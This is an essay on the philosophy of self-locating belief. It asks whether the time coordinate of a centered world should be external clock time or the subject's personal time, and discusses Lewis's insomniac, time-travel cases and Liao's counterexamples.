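# Personal time and external time in self-locating belief

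## What is a center, and why does it contain a time?

A self-locating belief, also called a belief *de se* ("about oneself"), is a belief about one's own position in the world, for example that it is now noon, that one is on the fifth floor, or that one is the person everybody is looking for. The usual model of such a belief starts with a possible world, which is a complete way things could be, including its whole history. It then adds a center, a marked position in that world where the subject might be. A possible world together with a center is called a centered world. The center normally includes a time, because the same person in the same room can be right to think "it is noon" at one moment and wrong an hour later. It is not obvious whether this should be external time or personal time. External time is measured by the clocks around the subject. Personal time follows the order and pace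 of the subject's own life or processing, and can differ from what those clocks show.

### Belief as ruling out possible worlds

The belief that a certain glue dissolves in acetone has nothing special to do with the believer. The glue dissolves in some possible worlds and not in others, and someone with this belief takes their own world to be one where it dissolves. On this picture, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and to believe it is to take one's own world to be in that set. Learning narrows the set of worlds that might, for all one knows, be one's own, and someone who knew everything would have exactly one left.

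In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) gave up this picture, which had been his own, because he thought that such a subject might still have something to learn. He imagined two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Perhaps, Lewis suggests, each sees every part of the world equally well and so cannot tell where he is viewing it from. If the manna-thrower found out that he lives on the tallest mountain, he would learn something. He had already ruled out every world but one, so he would be ruling out a position within that world.

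Lewis grants, for the sake of argument, that there is a second world, alike in every quality, in which the gods have traded places. Even if the god knows which of these two worlds he inhabits, he still doesn't know which of its two mountains he is on. The old picture therefore can't explain his ignorance as ignorance about which world is his.

The case is very strange, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) raises the worry that intuitions about such cases are a poor basis for choosing a theory. But it also collects more ordinary cases that support the same conclusion, several of them from the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. In another of his examples, a professor believes all morning that the department meeting begins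 at noon. At noon he comes to believe that it begins *now* and gets up from his desk, though he has learned nothing new about what time the meeting begins.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose objection the encyclopedia sets out, deny that such cases call for a special kind of belief. They explain the differences in behavior by differences in ability. If Mike's trousers are on fire, he and his friend may both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire and both want Mike to roll on the ground, but only Mike can directly make Mike roll. This neatly explains why two people act differently, but it is harder to apply to the professor, who could have stood up at any minute of the morning. Cappelen and Dever might answer that he is able to leave at noon only when it is noon. But then something in him must register that noon has come, and that looks very much like the kind of belief they wanted to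 avoid.

### The insomniac

Lewis gives his own example about time, which goes further than Perry's. An insomniac lies awake for hours on the night of 13–14 February 1978. His state of mind changes little, he doesn't keep track of the hours, and he wonders all night what time it is. He therefore lacks some knowledge, and Lewis asks what that knowledge is.

A man lies awake at night, wondering what time it is. He knows which world he lives in, and he knows about himself, if "himself" means the whole man who stretches from birth to death. He knows what path that man takes through space and time, and that the man spends this very night awake, wondering about the time. He could write a complete and correct biography of himself, including this night, and still not know whether it is two o'clock or four.

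Lewis concludes that time-slices of the man do the wondering. A time-slice, or stage, is a brief temporal part of a subject, the subject as it is at one moment. The slice at 3:49 a.m. can correctly believe that it is one slice of a man who lies awake all that night in that place, without believing that it is at 3:49. It has located the man but not itself among his slices, much as each god has located his world but not himself among its inhabitants.

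Lewis needs time slices here because of his general account of belief. On that account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and the property must be one that a thing has or lacks outright, not one it has at some times and lacks at others. Being at 3:49 a.m. is not such a property for the whole man, who is awake at 3:49 and at 3:50 as well, but it is for a slice of him. A reader who doubts that people have temporal parts can therefore accept the puzzle without accepting this way of stating the solution. Dilip Ninan notes in *Self-Location and Other-Location* that one can state the same proposal under other views of how people persist by pairing the whole individual with a time instead of using a slice. In both versions, the center contains a time because without one, every hour of the insomniac's night would count as the same position, and he would have nothing to wonder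 about.

Not all ignorance of the time is like this. In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam (2024) considers a person who wakes without an alarm and has not yet looked at a clock. In any one possible world, that person woke at exactly one time that morning, so the various times it might be belong to different worlds, and looking at the clock does rule out worlds. Adlam calls this superficial self-locating uncertainty. Uncertainty is pure when all the candidate positions lie in a single world and nothing in the subject's experience tells them apart. The insomniac's uncertainty comes close to being pure, since the hours at which he wonders all belong to one night in one world. It would be pure if his state of mind did not change at all. Adlam points out that nearly all everyday uncertainty about the time is superficial, so habits of thought that people formed on waking up may be a poor guide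 to cases like his.

### Two formats for a center

The older of the two usual ways to mark a position in a world comes from W. V. Quine's *Propositional Objects* (1968), and Lewis retells its main example. A dog is chasing a cat, and the cat wants to get onto a roof. Suppose that what the cat wants is the set of possible worlds in which it is on the roof, and what it fears is the set in which the dog has it. Now take a world with many similar cats, dogs and roofs, where one cat just like ours sits safely on a roof and another just like ours is in a dog's jaws. Is this a world the cat wants or a world it fears?

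The remedy is to pair each world with a designated point in space and time. A pair is centered on a cat if the point is at the center of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. The cat wants the pair that joins the troublesome world to a point in the safe cat and fears the pair that joins the same world to a point in the captured cat, so no single pair is both wanted and feared. A center contains a time because time is one of the point's four coordinates. Quine did not in the end adopt the theory, but philosophers still use the format of pairing a world with a point.

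A point picks out a cat only if no two cats can be in the same place at once. Lewis recognized this assumption and suggested in passing that one might designate an inhabitant of the world instead. The format that has since become standard is a triple of a world, a time and an individual, written (*w*, *t*, *i*). Some writers use other formats, and Adlam, for example, allows the center to be a place, a time or a particular embodied observer. The triple fits Lewis's talk of properties, since each property corresponds to the set of triples in which *i* has the property at *t* in *w*. The content of the belief "it is 9 a.m." is the set of all triples whose time is 9 a.m.

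According to Ninan, a centered world (*w′*, *t′*, *x′*) is compatible with what a subject *x* believes at time *t* in world *w* if and only if *x′* has, at *t′* in *w′*, every property that *x* takes herself to have at *t* in *w*. She believes a content, which is a set of these triples, when it includes every centered world compatible with her beliefs. Her belief is true when the set also includes her actual position (*w*, *t*, *x*). In Ninan's example, two people each think "a bear is attacking me", but one of them faces only a man in a bear suit. They believe the same set of triples, but only one belief is true, because the set includes the position of the person facing a real bear but not the other person's.

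At 3:49, the centered worlds compatible with the insomniac's beliefs include ones centered on him at 1:15, at 3:49 and at 5:00, all in the one world he knows to be his. He is lying awake in all of them, so he believes that he is lying awake. Only some are centered on 3:49, so he does not believe that it is 3:49. If he turned on the light and read the clock, only those would remain compatible with his beliefs.

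Ninan says that the condition does not reduce belief to something simpler, since it already uses the idea of what a subject believes about herself. It also relies, without explanation, on the idea of having a property *at* a time.

Perry drew a different lesson from these examples. He held that people believe ordinary propositions, and he located the difference in the believer's internal state, which determines different propositions in different surroundings. When the professor is in the state one might express as "it is noon now", that state determines a proposition about one time on Monday and about another on Tuesday. So Perry's theory also needs a time, but it places that time in the surroundings of the thought, whereas Lewis places it in the content.

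### Degrees of belief

Belief comes in degrees, and rational choice depends on those degrees. Lewis held that decision theory changes very little if all belief is self-locating. The space of possibilities is made up of centered worlds instead of worlds. The subject still has probabilities over that space, and each centered world still has a utility, which measures how much the subject would like to be in that situation. Probabilities and utilities together still guide action.

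He shows why points finer than whole worlds are needed with another of Perry's characters, the amnesiac Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of the stacks at Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. A world in which both men go down is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener. A theory that attached utilities only to whole worlds would give these two outcomes the same utility, but Lingens has to weigh them against each other.

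Credence is degree of belief, measured as a probability. A subject with credences over centers gives each centered world a number from zero to one, and the numbers add up to one. The subject's credence in a self-locating claim, such as "It is now 9 a.m.," is the sum of the numbers for the centered worlds where the claim is true.

Lewis's "very little" was too quick in one respect, because time creates a problem for conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences. Under this rule, a subject sets her credence to zero in every possibility that new evidence excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. A possibility at zero stays there, so she remains certain of whatever she was certain of before. Christopher Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs*, applies the rule to someone watching an accurate clock. At 9:00 she is certain that it is 9:00, and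 the rule would absurdly keep her certain of that at 9:01. She has to replace her 9:00 centers with 9:01 centers, and a rule that lets her do so needs some account of which later centers continue which earlier ones.

The insomniac example shows that a center needs a time, and these triples include one, *t*. But their format doesn't settle whether *t* is external time, the time on the clocks around the subject, or personal time, the point the subject has reached in its own life. The difference hardly matters for a person watching a clock, because her life and the clock move forward together. Most philosophers who use the triple have read *t* as external time. Shen-yi Liao's *What Are Centered Worlds?* (2012) calls this the standard interpretation and considers personal time as an alternative.

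## What is personal time?

The distinction between personal and external time comes from a defense of time travel. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) argued that a story about someone who visits the past can be consistent, although a world where it happened would be very strange. To show this, he had to explain how one journey can take two different amounts of time.

### A one-hour journey

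Suppose a man climbs into a time machine, spends an hour inside and climbs out a century after he left, or a century before. His departure and his arrival then seem to be both an hour apart and a century apart.

One proposed solution is to give time a second dimension, so that two events can be close along one dimension and far apart along the other. Lewis thought this would not be the kind of time travel found in stories. A traveler who went back to his childhood would not find his playmates there, because they would be somewhere else along the other dimension.

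Lewis keeps a single dimension and distinguishes two ways of measuring the journey. External time is time itself, and a century of it separates departure from arrival. Personal time is roughly what the traveler's wristwatch measures, and the watch has advanced by an hour. The hour and the century don't contradict each other because they are amounts of different things.

Sara Bernstein, in *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future*, points out that personal and external time can differ in speed or direction, and that some journeys involve only one of these differences. Ryan Wasserman's review *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (2026) gives an example of each. H. G. Wells's time traveler passes through thousands of years in less than a day, but he meets events in their usual order. For someone who takes an hour to travel one hour into the past, personal and external time differ only in direction.

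Lewis soon drops the definition of personal time as whatever the traveler's wristwatch shows. He points out that his own watch often differed from external time, though he was not a time traveler. A watch that runs slow measures neither external time nor its wearer's personal time. If personal time were whatever the watch showed, no watch could measure it incorrectly, and anyone whose watch stopped would be a time traveler.

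David Lewis replaces the wristwatch definition with a functional one, which identifies personal time by the role it plays. An ordinary life shows certain regularities when we put its stages in order of external time. Infancy comes first and senility last, memories accumulate, food digests, hair grows and the hands of a watch go round. A time traveler's stages don't follow these regularities in external time, but we can assign them different coordinates so that the regularities hold again. That assignment is his personal time.

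Wasserman illustrates this with Marty, who leaves 1985, spends a week in 1955 and returns to the exact place and moment of his departure. A bystander in 1985 would see him age by a week in an instant, with longer hair and fingernails. Hair doesn't normally grow like that, so although Marty's return immediately follows his departure in external time, his arrival in 1955 comes next in his personal time.

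Lewis claims that only one assignment restores the regularities, apart from the arbitrary choice of a zero point. We could count a man's personal time from his birth or from his tenth birthday, and every interval would stay the same. Changing the pace, however, would break the regularities. If we halved all the intervals, his stages would still be in the right order, but his meals would digest in half the usual time and his hair would grow twice as fast as other people's.

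Taken literally, this is too strong, because bodily processes don't keep perfect pace with one another. Ceiddwen Maslen (2024), in *Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel*, notes that a body clock is less regular than the average watch, and that coffee and stress can upset it. If a man's digestion slows while his hair grows as usual, no assignment will make both match the norm exactly. The regularities can settle the order of his stages, but they fix the intervals only approximately unless we decide which processes to trust.

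Maslen considers two ways of making the definition more exact. One is the counterfactual wristwatch definition, on which personal time is what a good watch would show if it were present at every stage of the person's life. A good watch is one that measures external time accurately when nobody is traveling in time. Wasserman had objected to such definitions with the example of a traveler who has a phobia of wearing watches in his time machine. If the traveler wore one, he would stop the machine at once, so the watch would never record the journey he is actually making. Maslen does not think such a contrived case matters much.

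The corrected functional definition instead sets a person's body clock by how his body would behave if he didn't time travel. If a full beard would take him a week to grow in the most similar possible world where he doesn't time travel, growing one takes a week of his personal time. Both definitions assume that a process runs at the same rate during time travel as outside it, and Maslen sees no way to avoid some such assumption.

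### The mountain railway

Lewis says personal time "isn't really time", though it plays the role in a time traveler's life that time plays in everybody else's. He compares the traveler's life to a mountain railway. On a winding track, a village two miles to the east might be nine miles away by rail, on a train that sets off toward the west. External time is like distance as the crow flies, and personal time is like distance along the track. The track doesn't add a fourth dimension to space, because how far down the line a place is depends on where it is in ordinary space. Similarly, the positions of events in personal time depend on where they are in external time, so personal time doesn't require a second time dimension.

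Lewis still thinks that personal time is enough like time to justify using temporal words for it, with due caution. As the traveler prepares to leave, we can say "Soon he will be in the past." We mean that one of his stages is slightly later than the present one in his personal time and much earlier in external time. *Time Travel for Endurantists*, a reply on behalf of philosophers who deny that people have temporal parts, argues instead that the order Lewis had in mind is causal and not temporal at all.

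We can also give personal times to events around the traveler, and Lewis calls the result extended personal time. If the traveler is about to visit ancient Rome at the time of Caesar's death, then that death is soon in his extended personal time, though long ago in external time. Suppose the traveler dies at seventy in personal time, and his funeral takes place in ancient Egypt three days after his death. The funeral then comes seventy years and three days after his birth in extended personal time.

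This extension has the odd result that one event can have two positions in a traveler's personal time. Similarly, if a railway line goes under a trestle at five miles and over the same trestle at seven, the trestle has two positions on the line. Suppose a traveler goes back at fifty and talks to himself at thirty. There is only one conversation, at one external time, but it happens both thirty and fifty years into his personal time. Each of his two stages has a single position, and the conversation has two because it involves both stages.

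Lewis warns against extending personal time to too many surrounding events. The more we include, the more of them will have several positions, until personal time is no longer much use for tracking the traveler's history. It remains useful for the traveler's stages. It separates the man of thirty from the man of fifty when external time does not, which is one reason to consider using it in a center.

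### Which stages belong to one life?

So far we have assumed that we know which stages are the traveler's. But a bystander who watched him talking to another stage of himself would see two people. It is even less clear which stages are his if he jumps instantly from one time to another, leaving no stages in between. We could say that one person vanished and a different but remarkably similar person appeared somewhere else.

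Lewis answers that a traveler's stages belong together for the same reason as anyone else's, mostly their mental continuity. From one stage to the next, most changes are gradual, and not too many things change suddenly at once. Many traits last a lifetime. Each stage also has the properties it does because of the stages just before it. But for a time traveler, "next" and "just before" have to refer to personal time, since his life is not continuous in external time. Lewis admits that using personal time to define the person is circular, because he has already used the person to define personal time.

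Lewis fixes this by defining a person and personal time together. We take some collection of stages as a candidate for a person, and some assignment of coordinates to those stages as a candidate for that person's time. We then check whether the stages, ordered and spaced by these coordinates, show the familiar regularities, the gradual change and the causal dependence. Lewis says that the stages make up a person, and the assignment is his personal time, if and only if all these conditions are met. This is rather like solving two equations for two unknowns, where we don't need to know either value in advance. Marty's stages fail the test when we order them by external time, because his hair grows suddenly, and pass it when we put his week in 1955 between his departure and his return.

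Lewis includes the condition about causes because of a case involving two men, Fred and Sam. Without this case, the condition might look unnecessary, since a life that passes all the other tests already looks like a single life. A demon chooses at random what Fred will be like, then creates him out of thin air, as if in the middle of his life. Fred lives for a while and dies. Much later another man, Sam, comes to resemble Fred as he was when the demon made him. The demon destroys Sam at the moment the resemblance becomes perfect.

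If we put Fred's stages, from creation to death, after Sam's stages, from birth to destruction, they look just like the life of one man who jumped into the past when Sam vanished. Nothing changes suddenly at the join, and Fred starts out with what seem to be memories of Sam's life.

But Fred's first stages don't depend on Sam's last ones. If Sam had broken his arm a minute before the end, the Fred of long ago would not have had a broken arm. The match between them may be a coincidence, or the demon may have remembered what Fred was like and guided Sam toward a perfect likeness. In the second case, the match has a causal explanation, but of the wrong sort. Fred and Sam are therefore two people, and the order that joins their lives is not anyone's personal time.

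### The lonely electron

Wasserman objects that Lewis's definition covers only people and other living things, which have hair to grow and food to digest. Other things could also travel in time, and some of them never change. He imagines a world containing only one electron and asks whether it is moving toward the future in the normal way or traveling steadily into the past. Its charge is the same at every moment, so its stages form the same pattern in either direction, and the regularities Lewis relied on can't settle the question.

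For this reason Wasserman prefers to define personal time by causation, an idea he also finds in a 2000 paper by Phil Dowe. On this definition, a thing's personal time follows whatever causal relations make it the same thing from one moment to the next. An electron traveling into the past looks the same as a normal one, but its state at noon depends on its state just after noon, whereas a normal electron's depends on its state just before. Lewis already required causal dependence between the stages of a person, so the new definition keeps that part of his account and drops the part about hair and digestion.

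Andreoletti (2018), reviewing Wasserman's earlier book *Paradoxes of Time Travel*, doubts that this helps the electron. If causal relations between a thing's stages always bring about some change in it, an electron that never changes has no such relations, and so no personal time. Maslen replies that none of the main theories of causation requires an actual change. According to counterfactual theories, for example, it is enough that the later stage would have been different if the earlier one had been. An electron can meet that condition without changing.

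Maslen has a different worry, that causes give an order but no durations. Suppose that someone enters a time machine at 10 a.m. to see the morning's sunrise again, and reaches 6 a.m. after 56 minutes. We can infer from causation that the departure comes before the arrival in her personal time, but not that the trip took 56 minutes rather than 57. From causal order alone, we can compare two intervals only when one contains the other.

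This matters most for travel into the future. If an hour passes in the machine while a hundred years pass outside, the traveler's stages come in the same order in personal and external time, so order alone can't show that anything unusual has happened. Wasserman hopes that causation can provide a measure as well as an order, but he concedes that he has not defined "causal distance" precisely, so it is unclear how much personal time passes for someone who spends seventy years frozen in ice. As things stand, causation is the better guide to the order of a thing's stages, but we still need some process that runs at a steady pace to measure how much personal time has passed.

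### Traveling minds and reversed bodies

Maslen is mainly interested in fiction about transmigration, where a mind travels in time without any part of its body. For instance, an old man's mind jumps back into an infant, overwrites what was in the infant's brain and grows old a second time. This need not involve an immaterial soul, because on the computational theory of mind, which treats the mind as the brain's software, it resembles moving a program to different hardware.

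The old man's life contains two infancies and two old ages, so we can't sort them into one familiar sequence by looking at the state of his body. A watch doesn't help either, because it can't be attached to a mind. Maslen therefore proposes a definition that uses only mental regularities. These must include more than the accumulation of memories, since people form few new memories while they sleep, and personal time should still pass at night. Other mental processes, such as memory consolidation, do continue during sleep. A drawback of the definition is that it doesn't cover tables and chairs, which could travel in time but have no minds. Maslen also suggests combining mental regularities with the causal links between them, but this version also applies only to things with minds.

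The definitions also give different results when aging is reversed. In Bernstein's example, DeShawn is twenty-one and takes twenty years of personal time to travel twenty years into the past. His machine makes his body a year younger for each year of personal time, so he arrives with the body of a one-year-old. In order of external time, his body goes from infancy to adulthood, as bodies normally do. Bernstein concludes that Lewis's definition would wrongly imply that DeShawn is not a time traveler.

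Maslen thinks that Lewis's definition doesn't settle whether DeShawn has traveled in time, because aging is only one of the processes in his body and the others may run the other way. The causal definition implies that he has, because in the machine each older body is a cause of the younger body that replaces it, and this order is the reverse of the order in external time. The hero of the film *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* also has a body that grows younger, but his memories build up in the normal way and causes come before effects throughout his life. Both the causal and the purely mental definitions correctly imply that he is not a time traveler.

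### The traveling twin

Personal time is easy to confuse with proper time, a quantity in the theory of relativity. Proper time is the time that an ideal clock records as it follows a particular path through space and time. The philosopher Nathan Salmon even lists "proper" and "personal" among the names for a time traveler's own time.

The usual illustration is a pair of twins. In Wasserman's version Alice stays on Earth, while Bob makes a round trip in a very fast rocket and comes home younger than she is. Suppose that he flies to a star four light-years away at 80 percent of the speed of light, turns around at once and returns at the same speed. By clocks on Earth each leg takes five years, so Alice ages ten years. To find Bob's proper time for one leg, we square the years it takes by Earth's clocks, subtract the square of the distance in light-years, and take the square root:

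√(5² − 4²) = √9 = 3 years

Bob ages three years on the way out and three on the way back, while his twin ages ten, so Bob is four years younger when they meet again. His heart has beaten and his hair has grown at the usual rate as measured by his wristwatch. The effect is real. Hafele and Keating reported observing it in 1972, on a much smaller scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2013).

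Bob's journey took six years of his personal time and ten years of Alice's proper time, the time along her own path. Relativity gives Alice's ten years no special status as the journey's length in external time, or "time itself". An observer who flew past Earth at a steady 60 percent of the speed of light would measure twelve and a half years between Bob's departure and his return, but would agree that Alice's clock had advanced by ten years and Bob's by six. The encyclopedia compares such cases to the distance between Melbourne and Sydney, which is 800 kilometers by the main highway and 1,200 by the coast road, with neither figure more correct than the other.

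The longest proper time that any path between two events could have doesn't work as a measure of external time, because intervals of a single external time should add up. Between Bob's departure and his return, the longest proper time is Alice's ten years. But it is three years between his departure and his turn at the star, and another three between the turn and his return, for a total of six.

Wasserman concludes that the twins' proper times don't match each other, but that neither twin has a mismatch with external time, so Bob is not a time traveler by Lewis's definition. Lewis could accept that or change the definition, but Wasserman thinks it more plausible to say that our ordinary talk of time travel doesn't settle the case. John Carroll, in a review of Wasserman's earlier book, *Paradoxes of Time Travel*, is blunter and says relativity shows that Lewis's definition doesn't work. The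 encyclopedia adds a harder case, due to Kurt Gödel, in which spacetime is so twisted that a rocket can reach its own past on an ordinary flight. In that case, it says, the idea of external time "loses its grip".

Proper time is not personal time either, because personal time depends on what goes on in the subject's life. Proper time belongs to a path, whatever is on it, so a stone in Bob's rocket would also have a proper time of six years. So would a frozen passenger, even if nearly all the processes that Lewis used to define personal time had stopped.

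For subjects who stay on Earth, relativity makes clocks differ by far less than a second over a lifetime, so in practice "external time" can mean the time on the clocks around them. Their personal time can differ from external time by much more if something interrupts or slows the processes that make up their lives.

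## Which coordinate can tell a subject's moments apart?

A center has to mark exactly one position. If two positions share a center, no belief in the model can be true at one and false at the other, because a belief is a set of centered worlds that either includes that center or doesn't. In an ordinary life, external time and personal time both give every moment its own center. Liao asks whether this holds in every possible life, and finds a counterexample to each of the usual formats for centers. Putting personal time in the center solves one of his problems but faces another.

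### One shopper, twice

Quine's format, a world with a point in space and time, is the first to fail. Perry has just realized that he is the shopper with the torn sack of sugar. Unknown to him, a conscious ghost occupies the same place at the same moment, and the ghost isn't spilling sugar. Perry's belief "I am the messy shopper" should be true of Perry and false of the ghost. But they share a point and therefore a center, so the belief is true of both or of neither.

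The standard triple of a world, a time and an individual avoids this problem, because Perry and the ghost are different individuals. Liao gives a counterexample that uses time travel. Young Perry is pushing his cart and trailing sugar. Later in his life he travels back to that moment, so Old Perry is there too, standing somewhere else and making no mess. Young Perry and Old Perry are one individual at one external time in one world, so they share a triple, and again "I am the messy shopper" can't be true of one and false of the other.

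Adding some ignorance makes the case worse for the standard format. Suppose Perry knows the whole history of his world, including that he is present at that moment both as a thirty-five-year-old and as a sixty-year-old, but after a blow to the head he can't tell which of the two he is. He is in the same predicament as Lewis's gods. Yet only one triple is compatible with what he knows, so the standard format implies that he has nothing left to wonder about.

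If the time in the triple is personal time, Young Perry and Old Perry have different centers. Personal time orders a person's stages so that they follow the usual regularities, and Old Perry comes later because he has more memories and less hair than Young Perry. One center has Perry at thirty-five and the other has him at sixty, so the messy shopper's belief can include the first without the second.

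A skeptic might object that ghosts can't share a shopper's location and that nobody can visit himself. Liao replies that these metaphysical claims are contentious and that not everyone who uses centered worlds accepts them. Even if the skeptic is right, someone might still believe he is in such a situation, and a model of belief should be able to represent that belief.

### A life without change

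Liao objects to personal time by describing a world that contains only one person, where external time extends endlessly in both directions. The person feels the same pain at every instant, and nothing else changes either. We would ordinarily say that this life has many stages, one for each instant. But personal time follows the regularities in a life, and this life has none. We could number the stages forward or backward, or at double the pace, or give them all the same number, and no numbering would fit better than another. Because the life has no beginning, we can't count from birth either.

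The standard triple can tell the changeless sufferer's stages apart, since each has its own external time. Personal time seems unable to distinguish them, just as external time cannot distinguish the two shoppers.

If nothing in a world ever changes, the only beliefs that could be true at one instant and false at the next are those that somehow refer directly to a particular instant. A defender of personal time could therefore reasonably say that it has missed nothing, because the sufferer's stages don't differ in any way that a belief needs to capture.

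That defense works only because the world is so empty. Suppose we add a candle in the next room, where the sufferer can't see it, and she believes at every instant that it is burning. Her belief is true until the candle goes out and false afterward, though nothing in her has changed. A center must therefore distinguish her earlier stages from her later ones, but if we define personal time by regularities in her own life, it still gives no basis for doing so.

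### Does causation supply the missing order?

The causal definition looks better suited to this case, since Wasserman adopted it to deal with an electron that never changes. But causation only had to settle a direction for the electron, and the sufferer's stages also have to be told apart. If causation only supplied a direction along external time, the stages would still be separated by external time.

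But causal dependence gives an order as well as a direction. If the sufferer's pain at each moment persists because of her pain just before, we can trace the dependence from stage to stage without a clock. Of any two stages, one lies further along the chain, so no two share a position in the order.

Liao says that one person persists throughout, though he doesn't say that the pain at one moment depends on the pain before it. For both Lewis and Wasserman, persistence requires causal dependence. Someone who supposed instead that the pain at each instant has no cause would need another account of why all these pains belong to one person and not to an endless series of momentary people.

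Wasserman hopes that causation can also measure personal time, but this works less well here because nothing in the sufferer's life ticks, grows or decays, so we have nothing to count. We could measure a causal chain by the external time it spans, but then personal time would always pass at the same rate as external time. Wells's traveler would also spend thousands of years of personal time in his machine, which is wrong.

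So the sufferer's personal time has an order but no lengths, and the order is enough to tell her stages apart. We can stretch or squeeze the scale anywhere, as long as later stages keep higher numbers. "This is later than that" is then definitely true or false in her personal time, but "an hour has passed" is not.

Liao says that no assignment of personal times can pick out any of the stages uniquely. Perhaps he is demanding something stronger, that a stage's coordinate should distinguish it from all the others by its place in the pattern. An order can't do this for the sufferer, because each of her stages has an endless series of similar stages on either side. But external time can't do it in Liao's original world either, because each instant there has an endless series of similar instants on either side.

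A defender of external time may reply that the center contains the instant itself and doesn't need a description of it. A defender of personal time can make the same reply. Cody Gilmore, in *The Metaphysics of Mortals*, assumes that every material object has its own series of "moments", which are not instants of external time. At each moment the object is normally present at some instant. Gilmore leaves open whether moments are basic or can be explained in other terms. Someone who accepts moments could put one in the center, just as others put in an instant.

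Liao's objection therefore works against personal time as Lewis first defined it, but it works against a causal version only if we hold personal time to a standard that external time also fails.

### When the two times are interchangeable

We can now work out when the choice between personal and external time affects what a subject can believe. For a given subject in a given possible world, let *e* be the function that gives the external time of each of the subject's stages, and *p* the function that gives the personal time. A stage is the subject at one point of its life, so the argument doesn't assume that people have temporal parts.

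Once we fix the world and the subject, a self-locating belief is true at some of the subject's stages and false at others. If centers contain external times, we specify a belief by a set *A* of external times, and it is true at a stage *s* when the stage's external time, *e*(*s*), is in *A*. If centers contain personal times, we specify a belief by a set *B* of personal times, and it is true at *s* when the stage's personal time, *p*(*s*), is in *B*.

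Suppose first that both functions are one-to-one, so that no two stages share an external time and no two share a personal time. Each external time in the subject's life then leads to one stage, and that stage leads to one personal time. This gives us a conversion rule from external to personal times. Take any set *A*, ignore the times at which the subject has no stage, convert the rest, and call the result *B*. For every stage *s*,

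*e*(*s*) is in *A* if and only if *p*(*s*) is in *B*.

The two beliefs are true at exactly the same stages. The conversion also works in reverse, so the two formats are relabellings of each other and can express the same things. Lewis used similar reasoning when he replaced propositions with properties as the objects of belief. Each proposition corresponds to exactly one property, that of living in a world where the proposition is true, so nothing is lost or added by replacing the proposition with that property.

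Suppose two stages, *s*₁ and *s*₂, share an external time but have different personal times. Any set *A* either contains their shared time or doesn't, so a belief in the external format is true at both stages or at neither. In the personal format, the belief whose set contains only *p*(*s*₁) is true at *s*₁ and false at *s*₂. If the stages instead share a personal time but have different external times, only a belief in the external format can be true at one and false at the other. So the two formats can differ in what they express only where one of the functions gives two stages the same value.

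The argument doesn't depend on order or pace, so a subject's personal time can differ greatly from external time without affecting what the subject can believe. A traveler might leave the present at sixty and spend his last ten years in ancient Egypt. His final decade would come thousands of years before his birth, but no external time would contain two of his stages. "It is the first day of the flood" and "I am sixty-three years and forty days old" may then be two labels for the same position in his life.

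Gilmore holds that for anyone who isn't a time traveler, moments of personal time and instants of external time match one to one, and the match preserves both order and length. He also describes a man, David, who meets himself without a time machine, because time in his world is a circle and he lives longer than it takes to go round. As a boy, David is fond of an old relative who dies at sea. As an old man, he gets to know the boy and realizes that he himself is the relative. David is therefore present at some instants of external time more than once, at a different moment of his personal time on each occasion. Gilmore also leaves open the opposite possibility, that a subject at a single moment of its personal time could be present at two different instants of external time.

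The table applies the criterion to these cases, and to one more that comes up below.

| Life | Do two stages share an external time? | Do two stages share a personal time? | What separates the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life | No | No | Either time |
| The traveler who dies in ancient Egypt | No | No | Either time |
| Young Perry and Old Perry | Yes | No | Personal time |
| David in circular time | Yes | No | Personal time |
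| The changeless sufferer, with personal time defined by regularities | No | No definite answer | External time |
| The changeless sufferer, with personal time defined by causation | No | No | Either time |
| Someone in two places at once without time travel | Yes | Possibly | Possibly neither |

Each conversion rule applies to only one subject in one world. Someone who isn't sure which world she lives in may be thirty years old at nine o'clock in one of the worlds she considers possible and thirty-one at nine o'clock in another. The personal format can still express her belief that it is nine o'clock as a set with different ages for different worlds, but no simple phrase about her age will capture it. Her credences convert in the same way, since each center can keep its credence when it is relabeled. The formats could still give different results if she followed a rule that depends on the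 lengths of intervals, such as assigning equal credence to equal stretches of time.

### Temporal parts and a double index

Perhaps a center should contain a momentary temporal part of Perry instead of the whole person used in the standard triple.

Liao tests this proposal with Theodore Sider's definition. Something is an instantaneous temporal part of a person at a certain time if it is part of the person, exists only at that time, and overlaps (has a part in common with) every part of the person that exists then. Young Perry doesn't overlap Old Perry, who is also part of Perry at that time, so neither meets the definition. The two of them together do meet it, but they form a scattered object with two heads. Young Perry's belief that he is making a mess is plainly not about that object.

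Other philosophers had noticed the trouble with the definition. Nikk Effingham (2011), in *Temporal Parts and Time Travel*, argues that it conflicts with the claim, common among believers in temporal parts, that a person has a property at a time by having a temporal part with that property at that time. Kim and Sakon (2017), in *Instantaneous Temporal Parts and Time Travel*, discuss his example of a man, Marty, who sits looking at his new time machine while his later self stands across the room. The definition makes the pair of bodies Marty's only temporal part at that time, so he is neither sitting nor standing, and he has four hands and four legs.

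One repair is to count only parts that are like a person. Effingham objects that a momentary slice of an unborn child would then be a temporal part of its mother, and that it is unclear how to extend the repair to things that aren't people. He proposes giving up the rule about properties, and with it the requirement that a temporal part overlap everything present. But then the pair of bodies still counts as a temporal part of Marty, which Kim and Sakon find unacceptable. Marty's sitting body is the way it is because of how he was a moment earlier, and his standing body is the way it is because of how he was when he entered the machine. The pair doesn't depend in this way on any single earlier stage.

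Kim and Sakon keep the overlap requirement and define a temporal part relative to two times, one external and one personal. Suppose that at one external time Marty is sitting at age ten and also standing at age forty. His temporal part at that time and age ten is the sitting body, and his temporal part at that time and age forty is the standing body. The pair of bodies isn't his temporal part at any age, because it is bigger than Marty is at ten or at forty.

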